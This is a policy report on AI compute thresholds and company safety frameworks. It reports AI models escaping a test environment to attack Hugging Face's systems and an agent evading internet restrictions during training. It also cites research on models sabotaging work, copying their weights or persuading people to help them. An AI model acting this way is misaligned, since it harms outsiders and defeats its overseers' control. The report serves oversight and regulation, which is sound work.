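The state laws expressly include reinforcement learning, so the total is at least 1.1 × 10^26 and the company has trained a frontier model. Whether the synthetic data counts makes no difference here, but it would if the company had used only 1.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, because the total would then be 9.5 × 10^25 without the synthetic data and 1.05 × 10^26 with it.

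In the EU, the model is far above the threshold however its compute is counted. A model one-tenth the size would take 8 × 10^24 floating-point operations for pre-training alone and 1.2 × 10^25 in total. The Commission's method puts this smaller model above the threshold too, so a provider that counted only pre-training would wrongly conclude that it had nothing to notify.

The company's plans affect when its duties begin, because California also counts the compute that a developer intends to use. If the company planned only the 8 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and decided on reinforcement learning months later, it would become a frontier developer only when it made that decision. In the EU, the provider should estimate the total compute before pre-training begins and revise the estimate as training continues.

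### When another company continues the training

The European Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than one-third of the original model's training compute.

For the model at 1.2 × 10^26, the one-third threshold is 4 × 10^25. A second company that adds 5 × 10^25 therefore becomes a provider, and because the original model had systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified one does too. The second company must notify the Commission and take on the related duties. For models with systemic risk, the guidelines calculate the threshold from the cumulative figure. Counting only pre-training towards the original total would lower the threshold to about 2.7 × 10^25.

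The second company may not know how much compute the first one used. If it can't find out or estimate the amount, the Commission substitutes the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 for the original total, so the second company's threshold becomes one-third of that, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A company that adds 1 × 10^25 to our example model would then be at three times its threshold, although it would be well below the threshold if it knew the original total. This gives companies a reason to ask for the figure, but a developer that keeps it secret can create duties for its customers.

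The one-third rule leaves a gap just above 10^25. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and a second company adds 2 × 10^24, the combined total of 1.1 × 10^25 is over the threshold, but the addition is only 22 percent of the original. The second company is not a provider under the rough test, and the first company didn't do the extra training. The Commission could still designate the model or find the change significant despite its size. It says that few modifications currently reach one-third and that it may revise the rule.

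State law has a similar problem, for a different reason. If a model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train and another company adds 2 × 10^25, the result is a frontier model. But state law defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to cross the threshold, so the second company could argue that it is not one because it used only 2 × 10^25 itself. A regulator could reply that the definition refers to a total that includes the original training run. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the law covers them.

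The same question would arise if two unrelated companies agreed to train one model and contributed 6 × 10^25 operations each. New York has partly dealt with this by defining "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". California's list of definitions doesn't include the word.

### Fine-tuning and the 15 percent line

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examined ways to make a model more capable without adding to the compute that counts toward a legal threshold. They wrote before the state laws existed, when the main American rule was President Biden's executive order, which didn't specify whether fine-tuning counted. A developer could have trained a model to just below 10^26, continued training it on general data, and claimed that the extra training was fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos don't accuse any developer of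 having done this.

Pistillo and Villalobos thought counting all fine-tuning would be excessive. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute of pre-training, and the model-sharing site Hugging Face already listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. To separate ordinary adaptation from what they called disguised retraining, they proposed counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute. Several small rounds would be added together, so a developer couldn't avoid the rule by dividing the work.

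They derived the 15 percent from test loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. They used data from a 2022 study known as the Chinchilla paper. Its standard deviation is about 1 percent, so a 2 percent fall in loss is unlikely to be chance. In that study's scaling law, as they apply it, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.15. A 2 percent fall therefore takes 0.98^(−1/0.15), or 1.144, times as much compute, an increase of 14.4 percent, which they rounded up to 15.

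The calculation correctly gives the amount of extra pre-training that measurably improves a model's ability to predict text, but a regulator would also ask whether the improvement is dangerous. It may not be, and a dangerous improvement may require less than 15 percent extra pre-training. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1 to 1 percent of the original compute.

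Reasoning training is a more serious problem for the 15 percent rule. This form of post-training, much of it reinforcement learning, teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model that it believes OpenAI built on GPT-4o. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 48 to 77 percent. Epoch estimates that the reasoning training took less than 10 percent as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. Some of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer, and OpenAI hasn't confirmed that it built o1 on GPT-4o. Even so, the 15 percent rule would probably have left out one of the largest improvements of that period.

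One of the paper's examples is wrong. Pistillo and Villalobos write that with a 15 percent line, models developed with 1.5 × 10^25 operations would fall within the American threshold of 10^26. But 15 percent more training would bring such a model to only about 1.7 × 10^25. To reach the threshold, it would need another 8.5 × 10^25 operations, more than five times its original training. A model would have to start at about 8.7 × 10^25 for 15 percent more training to bring it to 10^26.

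The figure probably comes from taking 15 percent of 10^26, which is the amount of fine-tuning for a model already at the threshold. The mistake barely affects their argument, because they used the figure to show that a regulator would have fewer than ten developers to watch, and the developers above 8.7 × 10^25 are a subset of that group.

The states count more computing power than the paper recommended. If a company trains a model with 9.2 × 10^25 operations and fine-tunes it with another 10 percent, the total is just over 1.01 × 10^26. That makes it a frontier model in California, while under the 15 percent rule the fine-tuning would not have counted. Legislators could count everything because no duty applies until the total exceeds 10^26, which excludes nearly all of the small modifications that worried Pistillo and Villalobos.

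### Reuse, expansion and inference

The other three techniques in the paper reduce the training compute that a developer needs for a given level of performance. Counting every operation in the final run would not fully solve the problem, because the developer performs fewer operations. For each technique, the paper estimates the reduction and proposes an adjustment to the threshold.

| Technique | Estimated saving in training compute | Proposed remedy |
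|---|---|---|
| Model reuse, including distillation | Up to about 10 times | Cover the new model whenever its teacher is above the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold, to 10^25 in the US and 10^24 in the EU |
| Model expansion | 20 to 76 percent | Lower the threshold to 5 × 10^25 in the US and 5 × 10^24 in the EU, or to 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^24 to be cautious |
| More inference | About 100 times for 100 to 1,000 times more inference; more in maths and coding | Convert the extra inference into equivalent training compute and add it to the total |

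Model reuse covers distillation and two related methods from reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, a trained model guides a new one, which can eventually outperform it. In reincarnation, the developer reuses the results of earlier training to speed up a new run. The evidence for a tenfold saving is mixed. One group of distilled models matched ordinary ones with a 2.5-fold saving in compute, while MiniMA's developers reported a fiftyfold saving for their distilled model. A kickstarted model needed about a tenth of the usual training steps.

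Some of the paper's examples measure model size instead of compute. TinyBERT, for instance, has 7.5 times fewer parameters than its teacher, but a small model can still need a lot of compute if the developer trains it on more data. A smaller student may also be less capable than its teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that most of the experiments were not designed to measure savings, so the figure of ten is better treated as a rough upper estimate than as a conversion rate for a statute.

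Model expansion means adding new, untrained parameters to a partly or fully trained model. The larger model then learns faster than one trained from scratch, and in one experiment the expanded models needed about half the usual compute. Under current law, a developer can't treat the training before and after expansion as separate runs, because the EU guidelines count the compute behind any reused weights and the state laws include "other material modifications" to an earlier model. But if the combined compute is below the threshold, the model stays outside the category however well it performs.

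Inference is the computing a model does when it answers a request. A developer can improve the answers by letting the model think for longer or by generating many attempts and choosing the best. Pistillo and Villalobos give the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations that normally uses 10^11 per request. They would treat the model as equivalent to one trained with 10^26 if the developer raised the operations per request to 10^15. They call this increase three orders of magnitude, although it is four. The difference doesn't change the result, because they expect most capabilities to level off after an increase of two or three orders of magnitude.

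A rule that counted inference would be hard to apply. Training compute is fixed once training ends, but inference compute can change with every request, and a customer who runs the model on its own computers may decide how much to use. The same model could then be below the threshold when one company runs it and above it when another does. The paper also notes that developers have a reason not to rely on this route, because it makes every answer more expensive.

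Epoch AI adds that tools can also improve a model without any additional training compute. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, makes a general model a far better programming assistant by connecting it to outside tools and databases.

### A teacher that stays inside the company

The hardest case in the paper is what Pistillo and Villalobos call an "incognito" model. A company trains a teacher model above the threshold, never releases it, and sells a distilled student model that is below the threshold. Suppose the teacher took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and the student took 6 × 10^24, and generating the student's training data with the teacher took another 1 × 10^24.

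In the EU, the provider can leave the teacher's training out of the student's total but must include the compute used to generate the teacher's private data. The student's total is therefore 7 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU threshold. The student could still be classified as having systemic risk if it matched the most advanced models or if the Commission designated it. The provider may have no duties for the teacher, because most duties depend on placing a model on the market. However, the Commission considers a model to be on the market if a company uses it in internal processes essential to a product or service for others. It is debatable whether training a student is such a process.

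The guidelines also contain a possible argument against the company. They mention distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, and then treat all of a provider's later development as part of the original model's lifecycle. On that reading, the student might be a version of the teacher, with the same duties. But the annex expressly excludes the teacher's training compute, which would make little sense if every student inherited its teacher's status. The guidelines don't explain how to reconcile the two passages.

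California's law covers the teacher model even if the company never releases it. If the company is a large developer, its duties on frameworks and internal use also apply to the model. An unreleased teacher is therefore more visible in California than the paper suggested, at least if the company follows the law.

Training the student takes 6 × 10^24 operations, or 7 × 10^24 with the synthetic data, so it is not a frontier model and the company can release it without a transparency report. A regulator might argue that distillation is a "material modification" of the teacher, but this reading is strained if the student starts with new weights, and stronger if it starts with some of the teacher's. Under the California Legislature's wording, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report a serious incident involving the student or any other foundation model below the threshold. The public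 would therefore have no report on the student, and the state would have only a confidential summary about the teacher, which nobody outside the company could use.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. At the paper's rough price of $100 million for 10^26 operations, our student would have cost about $6 million and fallen within the law. The March 2026 amendment removed the clause, as Cooley notes, along with the requirement that a frontier model cost more than $100 million to train. New York gave up its coverage of distilled models for consistency with California, and its law now treats the teacher and the student much as California's does.

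The original clause was close to the first remedy that Pistillo and Villalobos propose for model reuse, which would cover any student model whose teacher model is above the threshold. This is more precise than lowering the threshold tenfold for every distilled model, but it only works if the regulator knows about the teacher. They acknowledge that the remedy depends on how thoroughly authorities verify developers' reports and whether authorities look for models that a company has kept to itself.

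### Ordinary reasons for a lower total

Companies have good reasons to use these techniques even where no threshold exists. A smaller model is faster and cheaper to run, which matters a great deal to a company answering millions of requests. Epoch AI says leading developers distil their models for this reason, and cites Meta, which used a larger model called Behemoth to help train the smaller Llama 4 models. Expansion also saves money. Pistillo and Villalobos agree that model reuse is an important scientific development.

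Distillation would also be an expensive way to avoid a rule, because the company has to train the large teacher first and so uses more compute in total than if it had trained only the student. In California, training the teacher also makes the company a frontier developer. In return, it avoids a transparency report on the student, a modest benefit for a company that has to publish a framework anyway. A company that buys access to someone else's teacher avoids most of these burdens, but it has no large model of its own for the law to cover.

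Reasoning training can also lower the total compute. Epoch AI found that it improves a good base model far more, per operation, than further pre-training does. The early training of DeepSeek's R1-Zero raised its score on a difficult maths competition from 10 to 71 percent, with about one-fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training. A developer that understands this will use additional compute for reasoning training and may get a better model from a smaller total.

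Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training compute than the older GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was generally more capable. This outside estimate doesn't establish whether either model exceeded the 10^26 threshold. But it does show that a company can reduce its training compute from one flagship model to the next for reasons unrelated to a legal threshold.

The reduction in total training compute may not last. In 2025 Epoch AI reported that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- or fivefold a year. If reasoning training used 10 percent as much compute as pre-training, one more tenfold increase would bring it to the same level. Its growth has to slow once it takes up most of a company's chips, but by then it could have pushed totals back up. Because the EU and the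 states both count reinforcement learning, a developer whose pre-training run is well below a threshold could still cross it months later.

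## Categories that companies define for themselves

California's law applies to a model based on the amount of compute used to train it, but developers set the safeguards the model needs in their own frontier safety frameworks. A developer writes the categories, tests its own models against them and decides what each category requires, so it can put a model in a category with weaker requirements by interpreting its own definitions narrowly.

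### From a test score to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is a typical example. The second version, dated 15 April 2025, tracks whether models can help with biological and chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or speed up AI research. A model reaches the High level in one of these areas if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and the Critical level if it creates a new kind of threat. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far more than the 50 casualties or $1 billion in California's definition of catastrophic risk.

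The process starts with automated tests. OpenAI decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a level, and staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The panel considers all the available evidence, so a high score alone doesn't determine the level. It can decide whether the model has reached the level or ask for more research. Before release, a model at High needs adequate safeguards, which staff describe in a Safeguards Report. A model at Critical also needs them during development. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the panel, although OpenAI's board can reverse it.

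Each of these steps involves judgement. In doubtful cases, the panel also decides whether the framework covers a model. A model that OpenAI distils or fine-tunes from one below High normally needs no extra safeguards unless there is reason to expect a significant jump in capability. OpenAI can reduce its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, but it must say so publicly and remain more protective than the competitor.

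Companies can also change their categories. Google DeepMind added areas of risk in the third version of its framework, published in September 2025 (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). In the second version of its own framework, OpenAI removed persuasion and moved "long-range autonomy" from the tracked categories to a list of research topics. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, enough for a serious cyberattack, for example. OpenAI said its understanding of the threat wasn't mature enough for the stricter treatment. Ten months later, it cited the absence of this ability to explain why a safeguard didn't apply.

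### Which document the law enforces

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a company that ignores a clause in its own framework may now be breaking the law. A court may then have to decide what the clause means. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but nobody has yet tested whether they would treat a safety framework the same way.

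Companies can also choose which document is their legal framework. Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to serve as its legal framework and said that its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. OpenAI made a similar division on 28 May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is now its official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework for the EU. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the basis of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

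OpenAI's legal framework defines its highest cyber tier almost exactly as the older Preparedness Framework defines Critical. But the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards, and the legal framework has no such clause. Under the legal framework, OpenAI may approve a model for continued development if the remaining risk is acceptable. A regulator could infer that development must otherwise stop, but this is much weaker than an explicit promise to halt. The legal framework also applies only "in some cases" to models used solely inside the company.

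Companies have a good reason to keep two documents. If a company could be fined for breaking any promise in its safety policy, its lawyers would probably advise it to promise less. A separate voluntary policy lets it go further than the law requires, but California may be unable to enforce the strictest promise. A regulator could still point out that, according to the legal framework, the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices".

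### GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

On 14 April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a family of models that it said outperformed some of its existing models on certain tests, particularly in programming. It didn't publish a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model", according to an article excerpted by AllSides, a news aggregator.

The next day, when OpenAI announced the new version of its framework, it promised to keep publishing its safety findings "with each frontier model release". The promise mentions only frontier releases, so OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4.1 is consistent with it. The framework applies to releases that could plausibly reach a capability level whose risks OpenAI hasn't already addressed. A model can be better at programming than some of its predecessors and still have no plausible chance of reaching such a level.

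OpenAI never defined "frontier model" and only gave o1 and o3 as examples in the framework. Its announcement also listed releases for which it had already published findings, including the small model o3-mini and two products, Operator and deep research, so readers could reasonably have expected a report on GPT-4.1. Outsiders also had little way to check the company's answer, because OpenAI would normally have published the relevant test results in a system card.

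SB 53 was not yet law then. Its definition of "frontier model" depends only on compute, so a large developer that released a mid-range model above the threshold today would owe a transparency report even if it had better models. The company can still define "frontier" differently in its own policies, so a model may count as frontier under the law but not under the company's definition, or the reverse.

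### GPT-5.3-Codex and the misalignment safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model that the company treated as High in cyber capability (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026). Among other duties at this level, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment (Appendix C.2) for large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards are meant to stop a model from acting against its developer's intentions, for example by sabotaging research or escaping control.

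The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and might have violated SB 53, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance". In the system card, it had already called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI said the model had not shown such autonomy.

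Taken alone, the clause supports the Midas Project, since it doesn't mention autonomy. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the same table, but in the column that describes the risk. There OpenAI wrote that models able to get around its technical controls could, together with long-range autonomy, prevent it from tracking other dangers. The safeguard could plausibly be read in light of the risk it addresses. Another table in the framework also supports OpenAI. Its response to long-range autonomy is to require a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High or Critical in any area, which makes most sense as a rule for models that have both long-range autonomy and a High or Critical capability.

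The appendix cited in the clause is a bigger problem for OpenAI. It lists arguments OpenAI can use to show that its misalignment safeguards are sufficient, including that the model can't act autonomously. OpenAI would have little use for this argument if a lack of autonomy removed the duty altogether. The appendix suggests that the duty applies to every High cyber model in large-scale internal use, and that OpenAI can meet it by testing the model for long-range autonomy and finding none.

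Other readers disagreed about how clear the text was. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, which covers the second version, listed misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use as "probably" required at the High capability level. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said of the disputed wording, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

The choice of reading mattered because OpenAI would have struggled to meet the stricter one. It admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of command-line computer tasks. It also monitored internal use of the model only after the fact, and conceded that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, which it didn't need to write under its own reading.

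The evidence about the model's autonomy was mixed. OpenAI reported "improved long-horizon autonomy" in simulated attacks, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. But the model solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, a test of multi-stage attacks by the security company Irregular. OpenAI told Nolan that its internal experts had confirmed the results of the substitute tests. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that the model was much better at sabotage than earlier ones and warned that such gains might weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model can't do, which is the kind of argument OpenAI made. Apollo's tests used short tasks, so they provide little evidence about long-range autonomy.

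The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, pointed out that SB 53 lets a company choose its own safety plan and change it as needed. OpenAI could have amended the clause first, but it published its interpretation the same day it relied on it.

California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, and Nolan mentioned no official finding when she returned to the dispute in July. As far as the public knows, the legal question is still open. The answer may depend partly on what OpenAI meant in 2025, because the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

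### Assigning a level without proof

In at least one case, OpenAI chose the stricter category when it could have waited for more evidence. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High while acknowledging that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that threshold. The model had passed the thresholds on three cyber tests, but OpenAI considered these results necessary but not sufficient for High.

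The gains over the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, were also uneven. The two models did equally well on professional hacking competitions. The newer model scored 90 percent on a test of exploiting flaws in web applications, up from 87 percent. It improved most on simulated networks, where it completed 80 percent of the scenarios, up from 53 percent. A company that wanted to avoid the High label could have cited the first two results, or the model's failure on CyScenarioBench.

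The label had practical drawbacks. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI delayed full access to the model for customers who wanted to build it into their own software and restricted high-risk cyber uses to vetted professionals. The system that monitors conversations also produced many false alarms on deliberately difficult examples, where only about a quarter of the answers it flagged were high-risk or harmful.

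OpenAI also says in its legal framework that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. In August 2026 the company asked California to add rules to SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The request makes a general wish to escape regulation a less convincing explanation, though it doesn't show how the company will interpret existing rules.

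OpenAI was less cautious about autonomy than about hacking. It assumed that GPT-5.3-Codex had High cyber capability because it could not rule it out. Without robust tests, long-range autonomy would have been hard to rule out too, but OpenAI relied on the absence of evidence for it. If OpenAI had applied its cyber standard to autonomy, even its own reading of the framework would have required the misalignment safeguards.

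### The Critical level and GPT-6 Astra

In July 2026, after OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, critics argued that the company had a Critical model. Nolan (2026) set out their case in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*

A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking well-protected targets, given only a general goal. Calvin said it looked "awfully like" the internal model had met the definition. Johnston thought so too on a plain reading, but acknowledged that the flaws used in the attack might not meet the "all severity levels" requirement.

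The first condition is hard to establish from one incident, which can't show what a model would do against many critical systems. The second fits the incident better, since one successful attack could be enough. But OpenAI could argue that the strategy wasn't new or the target wasn't well protected, and the framework gives no criteria for judging either.

OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the level but promised a technical report. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in Astra, a forthcoming model. OpenAI added that it had assessed previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High and that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack.

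This left the critics' question largely unanswered. OpenAI later attributed the attack mainly to a research model that was used only inside the company and was "comparable in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol". That model may be among the previous models OpenAI assessed as High, but the August statement doesn't name it. Models of similar size can also differ in hacking ability, so the assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't establish how capable the research model was.

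On 1 September, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model in cybersecurity, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). Critical is OpenAI's highest category, and the company had announced 25 days earlier that it couldn't rule out this classification. It began releasing the model to selected customers two days after classifying it. The Preparedness Framework allows the release of a Critical model if the safeguards are sufficient.

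The delay matters because OpenAI's rules require it to stop developing a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards. In February, OpenAI had treated a model as High because it couldn't rule that level out. The same approach would have made Astra Critical on 7 August and required OpenAI to halt its development. Instead, OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet its new security controls.

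OpenAI could reply that those controls were the safeguards the clause required, so a complete halt was unnecessary. The framework doesn't set a minimum for them or require outside approval. But OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, still described an update as something the company would do in future.

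The legal position also became less clear. In February Nolan described OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding in California, but in July she called the Preparedness Framework voluntary. Between the two articles, OpenAI published its separate legal framework, which doesn't contain the promise to halt. If only that document counts under SB 53, OpenAI would be breaking just a voluntary promise if it continued to develop a Critical model, though it could still break the law by misleading the public about the risks.

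The Hugging Face attack also revived the February dispute. The models had reportedly worked independently for days, so Johnston asked where the safeguards for long-range autonomy were. This complaint is stronger than the first, because OpenAI itself reads its framework as requiring those safeguards when a model has both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. OpenAI could still argue that a model under test isn't in "large-scale internal deployment", another term the framework doesn't define. In its August statement, the company acknowledged that its monitoring hadn't covered every training run or every use of a model with tools.

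### What a pause covers

When companies paused work voluntarily in August and September 2026, they also decided which activities the pause covered. OpenAI described its August measures in the statement of 18 August and *Path to Astra*. Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August. The Press Trust of India (2026) reported the wording of OpenAI's broader September pause, which came after an agent in a training run got past internet restrictions.

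| Pause | What it covered | What fell outside it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models "intended for deployment", for two weeks; its largest planned reinforcement learning run, until 28 August; Astra work that didn't meet the new controls | Smaller training runs and evaluations; Astra work that met the controls; pre-training, which OpenAI didn't mention |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, for several weeks; external cyber evaluations | Environments that Anthropic considered lower-risk |
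| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its "most capable models" | Less capable models; perhaps also training without tools |

The two-week pause in August applied to reinforcement learning on models that OpenAI intended to release. It would not have covered the research model, used only inside the company, from which the Hugging Face attack had mainly come. OpenAI took other steps that did cover research models. Immediately after the attack, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let some of this work resume under new controls. It also began requiring monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

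A company can train a model for research and later decide to sell it, or abandon a planned product and keep the model for its own staff. In its statement, OpenAI doesn't explain how it classified models whose future was undecided, and there is no evidence that it relabelled any to keep training them.

The September pause was wider, because it didn't depend on plans for release and also covered evaluation and everyday use of the models with tools. But the sentence is ambiguous. If "with tool-use" describes only inference, all other training of the most capable models had to stop. If it also describes training and evaluation, OpenAI could have continued to train these models without tools. OpenAI promised to read "tool-use" broadly, but it is unclear which models count as the "most capable models". Anthropic's pause depended on its own judgement of which environments were higher-risk.

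Outsiders could not have checked any of this from the announcements alone. OpenAI gave no start or end date for the two-week pause and described it in the past tense, so it was apparently over before the public heard of it. Customers can't see a training run stop, and a data centre may use as much electricity as before if the company moves the chips to other work. An auditor would need training logs and a list of the models and environments in each category.

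Some details OpenAI gave suggest that the pause was not purely cosmetic. It said that many Astra workloads were still on hold on 18 August, that the new security work had delayed its research, and that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the model use it covered. These are the company's own claims, but if they are false, they could violate California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An accurate statement about a narrow pause would not violate the ban, even if many readers took it to mean that all training had stopped.

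## Models used only inside the company

OpenAI used the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack only inside the company. Rules triggered by release, such as California's transparency report requirement and most EU duties on general-purpose models, may not apply to such a model. A company may therefore avoid these rules by keeping a model internal, without saying anything false about it.

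In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to keep a growing number of advanced systems internal, possibly for as long as the systems are in use. Staff might use such a system for legal work, programming or research, on anything from small tasks to long projects with little supervision.

OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it in March 2023, according to *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025). More recently, OpenAI was already working with GPT-6 Astra on 7 August 2026 and began releasing it to selected customers on 3 September, so the company had the model internally for at least 27 days. Some of that work was development, so the dates don't show how long ordinary staff had been using it.

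Neither case is evidence of evasion. A developer that tests a model thoroughly before release also keeps it internal for longer, and a rule that penalised the delay would encourage hasty releases.

### How a model can do harm before release

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, an essay from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, argues that powerful models can endanger the public while they are still in the laboratory. That would make them different from cars, which are crash-tested before sale to protect the people who buy them.

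One danger is theft, because anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. Withdrawing a model ends the risk of misuse by customers, but its weights can be stolen for as long as the company holds them, even if nobody is using them. Testing a model just before release does little to reduce the risk of theft.

Employees could also misuse a model, for ideological or practical reasons. Some have access to "helpful-only" versions, which developers have not trained to refuse harmful requests. A model might also act against its developer's wishes. According to METR, it could sabotage research, copy its own weights to outside computers or persuade people to help it, and some of this could happen during training.

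Stix and colleagues are most concerned about models that help build their successors. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so a company has a strong reason to automate their work. If the model doing that work were secretly pursuing goals of its own, it could influence the next model before anyone noticed. A company whose models speed up its research could also pull far ahead of its competitors without the public or the government knowing.

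These two works, published in 2025, were mostly about what future models might do. The Hugging Face attack has since shown that an unreleased model can harm outsiders by acting on its own. Keeping a model internal still reduces some risks, because a company can monitor its own staff more closely than millions of customers. METR also considers testing before release necessary. But a rule that applies only at release would come too late to prevent theft, sabotage or an escape during testing.

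### Own use and the market in EU law

The EU AI Act doesn't mention internal deployment. Pistillo says whether the Act covers it is an open question, but concludes that the Act applies to most internal use. He works at Apollo Research, which tests models for developers and could gain business if the Act applied more broadly. He also presents the opposing arguments.

The answer matters most for models that a company has no plans to release. A provider that intends to put a model with systemic risk on the EU market has to assess the risks across the model's whole lifecycle, including development before release.

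Much of the argument depends on the difference between a model and a system. A system combines one or more models with other components, such as an interface, a database or programming tools. Putting a system into service brings its provider under the Act, but for general-purpose models the article on scope mentions only placing on the market.

"Putting into service" includes supplying a system for the provider's "own use in the Union for its intended purpose". Giving an unreleased assistant to staff in a developer's Paris office fits this definition well. The Act also applies to anyone in the Union who uses a system under their own authority, and to companies elsewhere if the system's output is used in the Union. An American company that ran a system in the United States and sent the resulting research to its Paris staff could therefore be covered.

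However, covering only the system would not achieve much. The Act's heaviest duties for systems apply to listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and policing, and writing code isn't one of them. The duties to evaluate dangerous capabilities and reduce systemic risk apply to providers of models.

Pistillo therefore considers whether internal use could count as placing a model on the market. The definition includes supplying a model for "use on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity". The Commission's guide to product law describes commercial activity as supplying goods in a business-related context. The EU's deforestation law expressly counts use in a trader's own business as commercial activity. On this broad reading, a developer that gives its EU staff a model for their work has placed it on the market.

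This stretches the ordinary meaning of the words, since companies usually place something on the market by offering it to somebody else. The deforestation law can also be used against Pistillo's reading, because its drafters spelled out a company's own use and the AI Act's drafters did not do so here. He acknowledges that his reading would leave little difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service.

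### Recital 97 and the Commission's reading

Pistillo finds a stronger argument in recital 97 of the Act's preamble, under which a model counts as placed on the market when its provider integrates it into its own system and puts that system into service. Developers usually integrate a model into a system before relying on it internally, because a programming assistant, for example, needs access to files and tools. Without this rule, Pistillo argues, the Act could cover internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but not those built on the most capable general ones.

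Under the same recital, the duties on models should "in any case" not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes, if those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and the use doesn't affect the rights of natural persons. The words "in any case" suggest that this exclusion overrides the integration rule. A company must meet both conditions, so the exclusion wouldn't cover a model that screens job applicants, which affects people's rights even if it has nothing to do with the company's products.

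The recital then adds that models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations". This supports applying the obligations to the most powerful internal models, though a company could reply that no obligation is relevant until it has placed the model on the market. Recitals can help a court interpret the articles of a law but can't override them. This weakens both sides' arguments, since the integration rule and the exclusion appear only in recitals.

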